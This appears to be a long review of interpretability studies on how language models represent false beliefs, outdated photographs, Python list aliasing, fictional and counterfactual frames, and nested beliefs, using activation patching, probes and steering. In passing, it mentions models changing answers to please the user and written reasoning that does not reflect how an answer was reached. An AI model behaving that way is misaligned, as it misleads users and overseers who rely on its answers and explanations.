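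In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the same team (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) inserted a painting frame from a donor with a different colour, and the model again gave the colour from its own prompt. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from a problem specific to belief sentences. But both papers use similar prompts and the same method for finding subspaces, so they could share the same faults. An independent group would need to repeat the work with its own prompts to check this.

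## Does a false-belief task use machinery specific to minds?

A photograph can go out of date just as Anna's belief can. If someone photographs a blue cup and then paints the cup red, the photograph still shows a blue cup. A model asked what colour the cup is in the photograph has to give the cup's old colour, although nobody in the story has a false belief.

Psychologists have compared false beliefs with outdated photographs since 1990. Sahin and colleagues, who used the comparison to study language models, point to brain-imaging research in which one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responded more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Some researchers dispute that this region is specialised for reasoning about minds. For language models, there are three candidate explanations of success on false-belief tasks:

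- They have learned a template for this type of story. GPT-4's training data probably included many published tasks, as Keller and Eisenmann note.
- They have circuitry that deals specifically with beliefs.
- They have a general way of handling information that may be out of date, and they apply it to beliefs.

If models solve false-belief tasks with a story template, a task that isn't a story should depend on different attention heads from a false-belief task. If they use belief-specific circuitry, even a story about a photograph should depend on different heads. If they track outdated information in general, all three tasks should depend on the same heads.

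### The same problem without a mind

Sahin and colleagues wrote matching tasks about beliefs, photographs and Python programs. In one story, Bob moves a food truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the Python task, the program defines b from a list a, using either `b = a.copy()` or `b = a`, then changes one element of a from R to S. The model has to give the element at the same position in b. That element is still R after `b = a.copy()`, which creates a separate list, but it is S after `b = a`, which only gives the same list a second name.

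| Task | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the move: Elm Avenue | Alice sees the move: Juniper Lane |
| Photograph | Taken before the move: Elm Avenue | Taken after the move: Juniper Lane |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`: R | `b = a`: S |

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B. They copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token, from a donor prompt into the original prompt. In an example original story, Alice misses the move from Elm to Juniper, so the right answer is Elm. The researchers used three kinds of donor prompt to distinguish between the kinds of information a head might carry.

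| Donor story | Donor's answer | If the head carries "out of date" or "up to date" | If the head carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sees a move from Juniper to Elm | Elm | shifts towards Juniper | no change |
| Alice misses a move from Juniper to Elm | Juniper | no change | shifts towards Juniper |
| Alice sees a move from Elm to Juniper | Juniper | shifts towards Juniper | shifts towards Juniper |

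The first row is the most informative because Juniper is the wrong answer to both prompts. A head that shifts the model towards Juniper must carry information about Alice's belief other than the location.

### Divergence heads and retrieval heads

In Qwen's 48 layers, the heads that responded to whether the belief was out of date, which the researchers call divergence heads, were mostly in layers 29 to 35. The heads that carried the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups shared only five heads in the belief task. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects measured with the first kind of donor had a correlation of just 0.21 with those measured with the second.

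The third kind of donor changes both properties. The researchers then predicted each head's effect with this donor by adding its effects with the other two. If a head shifts the scores by 2 when only the status of the belief changes and by 0.5 when only the answer changes, the prediction is 2.5. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured effects, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two components taken separately. In Gemma, the predictions correlated at 0.99.

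This is good evidence that the two properties are separable, but it doesn't show that the two groups work together, because the researchers copied only one head at a time. It also doesn't mean that the model finds the answer by adding, because the right location depends on an exclusive-or of the belief's status and the order of the two streets, which no sum can produce.

Much the same heads mattered in all three tasks. Their divergence effects had a correlation of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.87 between beliefs and code, and 0.85 between photographs and code. The effects for beliefs were therefore at least as similar to those for Python lists as to those for photographs, which a template for stories wouldn't explain. The retrieval heads seem to be just as general. Their effects in the belief task had a correlation of 0.91 with their effects in a story with a question about where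 something was, but no belief or photograph.

### Borrowing a direction from another task

The same heads could still carry different information in each task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 divergence heads from the belief task and computed how each head's average output differed between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs on other prompts, to push the model towards the opposite status. The table shows how far, in logits, this shifted the model towards the wrong answer on belief prompts, after subtracting the shift produced by random vectors of the same length.

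| Source of the directions | Shift on belief prompts |
|---|---|
| Photographs | +23.2 |
| Beliefs | +20.9 |
| Python | +15.6 |

A shift of one logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7, so all three shifts are large. Reversing the directions reversed the effect, and assigning them to the wrong heads nearly eliminated it. The photograph directions did slightly better than the belief directions, although the researchers had computed the belief directions from the same prompts they tested them on.

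Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On photograph prompts, the belief directions had 68% of the effect of the photograph directions, and the code directions had 23%. On code prompts, the belief directions had 36% of the effect of the code directions, and the photograph directions had 39%. These comparisons all used the same 22 heads, so the gap can't come from using different heads for each task. The heads seem to carry a signal that the tasks partly share, along with information specific to each task.

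#### Out of date, or just first?

In the stories, the outdated answer is always the location mentioned first. A head that seems to encode that a location is out of date could therefore be encoding that it came first, like the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found. The Python prompts allowed a better test, because the researchers could move the relevant element within the list and the prompt. For the divergence heads they had found with code, similarities among the heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.85 with whether b was a copy and at most 0.21 with measures of the element's position.

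A further test used questions about elements that the program had not changed. For these elements, a copied list and a renamed list give the same answer, but the outputs of the divergence heads still distinguished them. The signal thus seems to reflect whether b is separate from a, rather than whether the queried value is out of date. However, position was a better match than copying in this test (correlations of 0.41 and 0.29). When the researchers matched the position of the answer across pairs of prompts, copying the heads' outputs between prompts still shifted the answer by about as much as before, so the effect does not require absolute position.

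### Redirecting attention with one direction

If the divergence signal tells the retrieval heads where to look, changing it should change their attention. Sahin and colleagues averaged Qwen's residual stream at the last token, after layer 41, over false-belief prompts and over true-belief prompts. The difference between these averages is a single direction, d. They then changed the vector x at that point in new prompts:

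x′ = x + 4d or x′ = x − 4d

The direction contains no particular street, because the locations vary across the prompts used to compute the averages. On false-belief prompts, 26 retrieval heads in layers 42 to 46 originally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting 4d made them attend more to the current location. On true-belief prompts, the heads originally attended more to the current location, and adding 4d made them attend more to the old one.

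The model's answers changed much less than its attention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including for control directions of the same length.

| Direction | False belief, direction subtracted | True belief, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 92.9 |
| False minus true belief | 94.2 | 64.4 |
| Random | 94.7 | 85.8 |
| False minus true, with shuffled labels | 92.0 | 78.2 |

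Adding the direction made the model give the old location on 31% of true-belief prompts. Subtracting it from false-belief prompts reduced accuracy no more than the controls did, although it moved the scores an average of 13.5 logits towards the current location. The original answer must usually have led by more than that. Part of that lead may come from retrieval heads in layers 36 to 41, which had already run before the intervention.

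One experiment measured how much of the shift passed through the later retrieval heads by leaving the direction in place but restoring the heads' original queries. This undid 21% of the shift on false-belief prompts and 58% on true-belief prompts, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads in the same layers. Inserting only the altered queries into an otherwise normal run reproduced about 30% of the shift for both prompt types. The direction therefore works partly by changing the retrieval heads' queries and partly through other routes. It can't produce the answer without components that store the two locations and others that retrieve one of them.

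The change was also four times as large as the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. At that size, the model's next word stayed the same on 91 to 99% of unrelated prompts, so the effect was not just general disruption. When the change was six times as large as the natural difference, 59% of answers to true-belief prompts were neither location.

#### A pointer or a preference?

With two locations, the rules "look for what Alice last saw" and "prefer the older location" give the same answer. They would differ if Bob moved the truck twice, from Elm to Juniper and then to Maple, and Alice saw only the first move. She would look on Juniper, which is neither the original location nor the current one. Two characters with different outdated beliefs would cause a similar problem, because a signal meaning "out of date" doesn't identify whose belief to retrieve. Sahin and colleagues suggest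 that a lookback might find the specific belief to retrieve after the divergence signal has chosen between old and current information.

The divergence signal also differs from the router in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. The router distinguishes a question about Anna's belief from a question about the cup, while the divergence heads distinguish an outdated belief from a current one when both questions are about the belief.

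### What shared heads can show

Finding the same components in two tasks is weaker evidence of a shared method than it seems. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for circuits, meaning small sets of components responsible for a behaviour, using six tasks that included addition, logic and school science questions. For each example, they ranked components by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples.

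Whether a mechanism appears general or specific can depend on the size of the components researchers examine. When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under one ranking method, and by 5.4 points more under a second. When the components were individual MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons that mattered varied greatly between examples, and a task's circuit typically contained only about 4% of those that mattered for any one example, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs under the first ranking method.

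This objection applies only partly to the false-belief results. Most of the components that Li and Subramani found in every circuit were MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, all six tasks shared 14 MLPs but only three attention heads. Sahin and colleagues measured attention heads and found clearly different groups for divergence and retrieval within the same stories, so these heads don't simply matter for everything. The steering results are also stronger evidence than overlap, because they show that part of the information the heads carry can be swapped between tasks. But the researchers did not look for individual neurons that respond only to beliefs.

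Their interventions also applied only at the last token. By then, the model may already have computed whether Alice saw the truck move. That step requires facts about people and what they can see, whereas the photograph task requires tracking the order of two events and the Python task requires knowledge of what `.copy()` does. A belief-specific mechanism could run at earlier tokens and pass its result to general-purpose heads at the last one.

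### Expecting a false belief

The Python results are evidence against a template specific to Sally–Anne stories, but a model could still use a more abstract template, in which something has an original value, the value changes, and a question follows. Studies of models' answers show that learned expectations affect how models handle these stories.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 versions of 12 stories. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it, either while the first is watching or while the first is away. Fourteen of the models were sensitive to this difference. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with a tenfold increase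 in model size. Learning from text can therefore produce some sensitivity to what characters know.

Each story ended with a sentence like either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the size of this effect in people was near the middle of the range for models. A plausible reason is that a speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it, so saying that Alex "thinks" it suggests that Alex may be wrong.

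In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used the same stories and checked that they did not appear in OLMo 2's public training data. The table gives the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models at the end of their main training.

| What the character knows | Last sentence | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | "goes to get" | 54% | 83% |
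| Missed the move | "thinks" | 94% | 98% |
| Saw the move | "goes to get" | 90% | 75% |
| Saw the move | "thinks" | 19% | 35% |

After "thinks", the 13B model named the old location 94% of the time when the character missed the move and 81% of the time when the character saw it. Its near-perfect score on false beliefs therefore mostly reflects a general tendency to name the old location after "thinks". After "goes to get", which doesn't suggest either location, the figures were 54% and 10%, so the model did use what the character saw, and used it more than it did after "thinks".

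Kouwenhoven and colleagues also computed a "think" vector from the difference between the two forms in OLMo 2 7B Instruct. Adding the vector to "goes to get" prompts raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered accuracy on true ones. Subtracting it from those prompts had the opposite effect. A fixed vector can do this by making the old location more likely regardless of what the character saw. The verb "think" alone can't explain the effect of the divergence heads in Qwen, since the questions about Alice asked where she would go, not what she thinks.

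#### How the expectation develops

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) followed OLMo 2 and Pythia models through training. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters performed above chance on the false-belief stories only late in training. The smallest OLMo 2 model never did. Neither did any of the Pythia models, which were trained on at most about a tenth as much text. Success required both a large enough model and enough training.

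The 13B model generally learned to report where an object was at the start and end of a story before it learned to answer questions about beliefs, as one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts. But the model also attributed false beliefs to the wrong character. In one story, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta knows where the wine is, yet the model tended to complete sentences such as "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with the old location. It was more likely to do so when David had missed the move, although what David knows doesn't affect what Marta thinks.

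The model seems to have detected that the story involved a false belief without reliably attributing that belief to David. A general divergence signal not tied to a particular character would produce this error, but the study did not examine the model's activations.

### Stories designed to be difficult

Longer stories test whether a model can keep track of several changes. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a method that builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone a fact or watching in secret. It searches for the combinations of actions on which a chosen model does worst. Accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B.

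These figures come from the hardest set of actions for each model, after a search for that model's mistakes. A model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time overall, but would score far below 50% on stories chosen because it had guessed wrong. In a random sample of the selected stories, accuracy was 61% for GPT-4o and 57% for Llama. Some of the difficulty was shared between the models, since GPT-4o scored only 68% on stories selected to fool Llama.

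Many of the mistakes did not involve conflicting beliefs. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions that every character would answer the same way and 58% on questions where the answer depended on the character. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models struggle even to track the state of the world. A tendency to expect false beliefs could also contribute, because some of the same-answer questions use the word "thinks" about a character whose belief is correct.

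Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested the state-tracking explanation by having a conventional program track the states. GPT-4o translated each story into a list of events, the program worked out the resulting states, and GPT-4o used them to answer the question. On MMToM-QA, a test about people's beliefs and goals in household scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3%, above the human score of 82.5%. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people, it rose from 41.8% to 88.8%, compared with 93.5% for humans.

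Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test parsing and state tracking. But the program also recorded which objects each character had seen, which is part of working out a belief. On MMToM-QA, most of the gain came from questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7%, compared with a rise from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs. The researchers inspected 40 remaining errors across the two tests, and the program's record was correct in 27 of them.

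More recent models are less easily misled, at least on short stories. In one experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where a character with a false belief should look. GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) altered standard tasks in new ways, using the principles behind Ullman's transparent bag. They found that models trained to reason before answering handled such changes better, which they attribute to finding the right solution more reliably rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

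Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning training made some open models worse at false beliefs after "goes to get". They compared next-word probabilities, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. A model that can write "Alice did not see the truck move" before it answers may depend less on the heads at the last token of the question. Sahin and colleagues studied direct answers to stories with a single move, so we still don't know whether the divergence heads control the answer when a model reasons at length or a story contains many events.

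## Do beliefs, counterfactuals and fictions share one mechanism?

The cup can be one colour in reality and another in Anna's belief, in what Ben said, in an old photograph, in a film, last year, or if things had gone differently. Linguists disagree about whether expressions such as "Anna believes", "in the film" and "last year" all work the same way, and each view suggests a different way a language model might be organised.

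### Several logics or one operation

Formal semantics describes a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it would be true. It treats "yesterday", "if", "possibly" and "believes" separately because different conclusions follow from them. "Yesterday" moves a statement to another time, while "if" and "possibly" concern other ways the world could be. "Believes" differs from the others because it can block a substitution that logic normally allows, replacing one name with another name for the same thing.

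In *Mental Spaces*, the linguist Gilles Fauconnier describes a woman, Ursula, who meets the spy James Bond and finds him handsome. Bond is posing as the wealthiest tea importer, Earl Grey, but the real wealthiest tea importer is the ugly Lord Lipton. Ursula thinks the wealthiest tea importer is handsome, but she doesn't think Lord Lipton is handsome, even though they are the same man. Philosophers call contexts like this referentially opaque.

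Fauconnier argues that opacity is not special to belief. In this theory, people build small, partial models of situations, called mental spaces, as they talk. Words such as "maybe", "if" and "she thinks" open a new space, and the people and things in it have counterparts in other spaces. A speaker can pick out something in one space with a description that fits its counterpart in another. "Ursula thinks the top spy is handsome" can therefore be true even if she doesn't know the man is a spy. The same happens with time, so "In 1990 the president was a student" can be true of someone who became president later.

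Descriptions of pictures also draw on facts about reality. Fauconnier, Almeida and Lisboa Júnior (2020), in *Semantics and Cognition*, discuss the sentence "in that picture Luke has stopped smoking", said of a picture that shows Luke, a chain-smoker, without a cigarette. "Stopped" implies that Luke used to smoke, which is true in reality but not in the picture.

The two approaches partly answer different questions. Fauconnier's *Mental Spaces* (1994) is about how people set up the situation a counterfactual describes, not about when the counterfactual is true. A model could likewise store the values of every frame in the same way and still make different inferences from them.

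The two theories suggest different results for storage and selection. If a model has separate machinery for each kind of frame, an intervention learned on hypotheticals should fail on beliefs, and beliefs should differ from every other kind of frame. If it has one operation for all of them, the intervention should work on both. Neither theory was about transformers. Steele and colleagues tested these predictions in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, and they say that their results do not settle how English works.

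### Nine kinds of frame

The experiments used three models with about 3 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. A typical prompt gave a cup's real colour, blue, in one sentence and its colour in a painting, green, in another, then ended with "Consider the cup." Other prompts replaced the painting with a film, a dream, a belief, reported speech, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical or a possibility. The prompts used four colours, and the order of the first two sentences was random.

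In Qwen, linear probes at the final "cup" identified the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%. A probe that could detect only which two colours the prompt contained would be right half the time, so the activation must also encode which colour belongs to which frame. Across the nine kinds of frame, accuracy for the non-real colour was 89 to 95%. With four wordings for each kind, it fell to between 69 and 84%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

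The frame itself, such as painting or reality, could also be read from the models' activations. A direction that separated painting from reality at "cup" did so at "bowl" too. Another direction separated film from reality in prompts without colours, so it can't just be a direction for colours. It carried over between properties such as height, wealth and material, with scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.89 in Pythia.

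However, the models do not seem to keep a lasting record for each object. When a prompt gave colours for both a cup and a bowl, the bowl's colours were almost as readable at the word "cup" as the cup's own. The difference was 7 percentage points in Qwen and 9 in Pythia, and it disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the models go back to the source of a value when they need it, much as in a lookback.

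### From one kind of frame to another

To test for a shared mechanism, the researchers used DAS to learn an eight-dimensional subspace that controlled the colour in one kind of frame, then swapped that subspace in prompts with other kinds. They did this for five kinds of frame, including beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals, and calculated a transfer index with the formula they used for asserted and derived beliefs.

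Suppose swaps in the subspace change 100% of answers for its own kind of frame and 83% for the other kinds, while swaps in a random subspace change 37%. The index is then (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73.

| Model | Average of three runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882 to 0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662 to 0.741 |

The researchers set 0.7 in advance as the minimum for calling the mechanism shared. All three averages passed, but Qwen and Falcon3 did so narrowly, and each had at least one run below 0.7. Four-dimensional subspaces gave similar results. A subspace learned from statements about the past also controlled statements about the future, changing 81 to 90% of answers, compared with 27 to 33% for random subspaces.

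Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals or possibilities was slightly higher than is usual between different classes of frame, so beliefs did not form a separate group. Paintings were the exception, because in all three models subspaces learned on paintings controlled other frames less well than subspaces learned on non-fictional frames did.

The probe results matched some of the groups that linguists recognise. A probe for one kind of frame scored 0.89 to 0.92 on related kinds, such as the past and yesterday, but only 0.53 to 0.76 on kinds from other groups. Similar wording may explain part of this, since a belief and a reported statement both need a person to hold or make them. Again, no special boundary separated beliefs from the other frames. None of the prompts replaced one name with another for the same thing, as the story about Ursula does, so the study doesn't show how the models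 handle opacity.

#### Does the subspace select a frame or carry a colour?

The transfer results could also be explained by a subspace that holds only the colour. Such a subspace would transfer to every kind of frame, just as the value slot transfers between belief and reality. In their example, Steele and colleagues learn a subspace from "if things were different, the flower would be white" and apply it to "Alice believes the flower is green". Each sentence has only one frame and one colour, so the model doesn't have to select between alternatives.

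As in the belief experiments, a donor prompt with a different colour can be used to distinguish these explanations. When the donor was a painting prompt of this kind, Qwen models of three sizes answered with the painted colour from their own prompt, and the measured intrusion of the donor's colour was at most 0.13. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the painting router also worked when the prompt said that a painting "shows" or "depicts" something. So there is good evidence of a router for paintings and for beliefs. The high scores for the other kinds of frame in the transfer test may partly reflect a shared code for colours.

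#### Stated and inferred colours

A shared code for values would still be a substantial part of a common mechanism. In Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers looked at the colour word itself and compared colours stated in the text with colours the model had to infer. In all three kinds of frame they tested, a subspace learned on one of these two cases partly controlled the other.

| Frame | Stated to inferred | Inferred to stated |
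|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Counterfactual | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The large difference between the two directions for counterfactuals disappeared in Mistral-Small-24B, so it is probably not a general feature of counterfactuals. Inferred colours also had something in common across frames, since a subspace learned on inferred beliefs controlled inferred colours in paintings almost completely, with a score of 0.996. This result comes from one model.

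### Averaged and learned directions

A simpler way to find a direction than DAS is to average the activations for each frame and subtract one average from the other. In Qwen2.5-3B, Steele and colleagues copied the part of the activation along this direction from a painting donor and measured how often the model answered with the painted colour. They compared the result with those for random and learned directions.

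| What they copied | Painted colour given |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.583 |
| Difference between averages | 0.583 |
| One learned direction | 0.883 |
| Two learned dimensions | 0.967 |
| Four or more learned dimensions | 1.000 |

The difference between averages did no better than a random direction. The researchers attribute the 0.583 to the donor's colour, which leaks through any direction when they copy it at full strength. That much leakage is surprising, because a random direction usually holds a tiny part of the difference between two activations. Still, the fair measure of what learning adds is the gain over a random direction, which is 0.417 for four dimensions.

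The averaged direction failed because it was the wrong direction, not because one direction is too few. A single learned direction reached 0.883 in Qwen and gave full control in Pythia and Falcon3. Only Qwen needs more than one direction for full control, although Steele and colleagues say in a summary of the work that full control needs "a subspace, not just a direction".

A toy example shows one way this could happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a painting and −1 for reality, and the second is 1 for green and −1 for blue. If both colours are equally common in both frames, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference, (2, 0), contains no colour, so copying along this direction changes only the frame. DAS learns from the model's answers, so it can also use the second number, and if the donor has the colour that counts as success, copying that colour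 is enough to succeed. The control with a different colour makes it unlikely that this explains the whole effect for paintings. But a frame signal that was the same in every prompt should remain after averaging, so the failure suggests that the signal varies from prompt to prompt or that other parts of the activation counteract it.

The researchers also added the averaged direction instead of copying along it, which produced the painted colour 48% of the time. Twenty random directions of the same length did so 16 to 58% of the time. In another check, three random directions ranged from 2 to 57%, so researchers who used only one for comparison could have concluded either that the tested direction had a specific effect or that it did not.

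#### When averages do steer

Averaged directions have worked in other studies. Feng and Steinhardt used an average difference to swap the binding IDs of two countries. Averaging suits this case because the binding ID stays the same while the country varies. Sahin and colleagues also used a difference between averages to redirect attention. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, added averaged differences to the activations of Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on 1,000 belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%.

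In these cases, much of what the researchers wanted to change was the same across prompts. Braun found that steering was less reliable when the individual differences matched their average less closely, which may have happened in the frame experiment.

A direction can also be shared across many domains without controlling the model's behavior. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in five areas, including empirical facts, logic and fiction. Probes trained on one area worked well on the others, so the same probe could classify both "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true.

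They then added such directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one area made the right answer about 5% more likely on average, relative to the wrong one, while the shared direction made it about 7% less likely. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shared direction may be a mixture of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. The shared direction also covered cases where a model changes its answer to please the user, which may have made it a poor match for factual questions.

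A model may keep fiction and fact separate even though these probes give similar readings for true statements about either. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested how models represent factual questions after different kinds of conversation. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed these representations. A story in which a language model with the tested model's name became conscious changed them somewhat more, but both stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model itself seemed to have played a role. This suggests that models keep clearly marked fiction separate from what they treat as fact, though the evidence comes from only two stories.

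### Reporting a colour and reasoning from it

A model that can report the colour of the cup in a painting should also be able to draw conclusions from that colour. Steele and colleagues tested whether reporting and inference depend on the same stored value. Their prompts stated an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Qwen2.5-3B always applied the rule correctly.

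The researchers learned one subspace that controlled the colour the model reported and another that controlled the person it chose. Suppose the cup is blue and the donor's cup is red. Swapping the first subspace changed the reported colour to red, but the model still gave the cup to Anna. Swapping the second made it give the cup to Ben, though it usually still reported blue.

| Subspace swapped | Qwen: colour changed | Qwen: person changed | Falcon3: colour changed | Falcon3: person changed |
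|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned on the colour | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Learned on the person | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The separation was much weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the person about half the time. The two subspaces were far from parallel in both models, with average cosines of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3. Pythia could not apply the rule, so it provides no evidence either way. Each figure comes from a single run.

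The researchers interpret this as a difference between the value a model reports and the value it uses in its reasoning. They connect it to evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. If these values are separate, changing the value a model reports for the cup might not change the value it reasons with.

A simpler possibility is that the model has already worked out "Anna" from "blue", and the second subspace holds this conclusion rather than another copy of the colour. We would then expect "blue" and "Anna" to occupy different subspaces. Reversing the rule would help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could copy the contents of the second subspace from a donor prompt with a red cup under the original rule, where the answer is Ben, into a prompt with a blue cup where red things now go to Anna and blue things to Ben. The answer should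 change from Ben to Anna if the subspace carries "red", but stay the same if it carries "Ben". Steele and colleagues used only one sorting rule and say that the experiment needs others.

### One router or several?

The shared router seems to conflict with the finding in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that belief and reality have separate routers. Steele and colleagues reply that this finding compares a non-actual frame (belief) with the default (reality), whereas the transfer tests compare non-actual frames with one another. A model could have one subspace for reality and another that beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals share.

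A signal that means only "not reality" would not be enough when a prompt contains two non-actual frames. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, a painting shows it as green, and it is really red. The signal rules out red but doesn't distinguish blue from green. To answer correctly, the model must also represent which frame the question is about, either in the shared subspace or elsewhere.

Nobody has tested whether the routers for two non-actual frames can substitute for each other in a prompt like this. One test would take a router learned on beliefs and copy that part of the activation from a donor prompt about a brown hat in a painting. The original question would be just "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red".

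| Answer after the swap | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Green | Beliefs and paintings share a subspace that records which frame to use |
| Blue | The subspace doesn't distinguish a painting from a belief |
| Red | The belief router can't select a painting, so paintings need their own |
| Brown | The subspace carries the donor's colour |

A test with three frames would also need a larger model than the main transfer experiments used, one that can already answer correctly about each frame. Those experiments used models of about 3 billion parameters, but *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that Qwen2.5-3B could not reliably keep a stated belief apart from reality in its answers. Worked examples raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy to 0.95 but led the smaller one to rely on the order of the sentences. Steele and colleagues also only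 partly separated the real and painted colours in the small models, which they attribute to unreliable answers when the question names a frame.

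## What happens when one belief is nested inside another?

A frame can contain another frame. "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is blue" describes what Anna thinks Ben believes. Anna may be wrong about Ben's belief, she may herself believe the cup is another colour, and the cup may not be blue. Anna's belief about the cup is first-order, and her belief about Ben's belief is second-order.

### Counting the perspectives

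A chain of k beliefs among n people can start with any of them, and each later person can be anyone except the one just named. We can leave out direct repeats by assuming that what Anna thinks she thinks is simply what she thinks. This gives

n(n − 1)^(k−1)

perspectives at depth k. Anna, Ben and Carol have 3 perspectives at depth one, 6 at depth two and 12 at depth three, which makes 21, plus reality. Five people have 1,705 down to depth five. Two people add only two perspectives per level, so the growth is exponential only with three or more.

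*EnigmaToM* (2025), which describes a method for helping language models with nested beliefs, uses a lower count that excludes chains in which anyone appears twice. For three people, that gives 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. The count leaves out what Anna thinks Ben thinks Anna thinks, which matters when she has lied to Ben and wonders whether he thinks she was sincere.

#### Storing them all

In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) stored every perspective outside the language model, in a program called SymbolicToM. The program keeps a separate graph of the facts for each chain of people, up to a chosen depth. When Bob moves some celery, the program identifies who witnessed the move and updates every chain made up only of witnesses. If Charles was there and Alice had left, it updates what Bob thinks Charles thinks, but not what Bob thinks Alice thinks.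 To answer a question, it picks the matching graph and gives the language model only the sentences that correspond to that graph, so a nested question becomes "Where is the celery?"

This raised GPT-3's accuracy on ToMi, a set of false-belief questions, by 38 percentage points to 92%. But the memory needed grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, and the experiments stopped at depth two. If memory runs short, Sclar and colleagues suggest reading the questions first and building only the graphs needed to answer them.

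Storing everything would also take a lot of space inside a transformer. Suppose each frame had its own independent role vector, as exact recovery from a tensor product requires, and each colour took up eight dimensions. Five people with beliefs nested up to five deep, plus reality, make 1,706 frames, so the colour of one cup would need 1,706 × 8 = 13,648 numbers. That is about as many as the whole residual stream has at one token in some large models. A model could use fewer, since most of these frames usually agree.

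#### Working one out when asked

The alternative is to store what happened and who saw it, then work out a person's perspective only when a question requires it. With ten events and five people, a record of who saw what has 50 entries, no matter how many beliefs the question nests. People can also watch each other secretly, so the record may have to include who knew that someone was watching.

*Mind the Perspective* (2026) builds each perspective from the one before it. For a question about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, the method first works out the story as Anna knows it, then works out Ben's view from that version. A third-order question takes three steps. *EnigmaToM* stores one graph for reality and one for each character, so its storage grows in proportion to the number of characters, regardless of nesting depth.

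In a simpler task, Tang and colleagues found that models gather the contents of a box once a question names it, which suggests that transformers work out answers when asked. They also tested whether models then process the changes to that box one at a time across layers. If so, probes should find its earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. In CodeLlama-13B, both appeared around the same layers, so the model seems to combine the changes in parallel. Small models that other researchers fine-tuned on a more abstract tracking task did combine changes across layers. Transformers can therefore learn to combine changes in sequence, but they may not do so when the text names every object they have to retrieve.

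### Second-order questions

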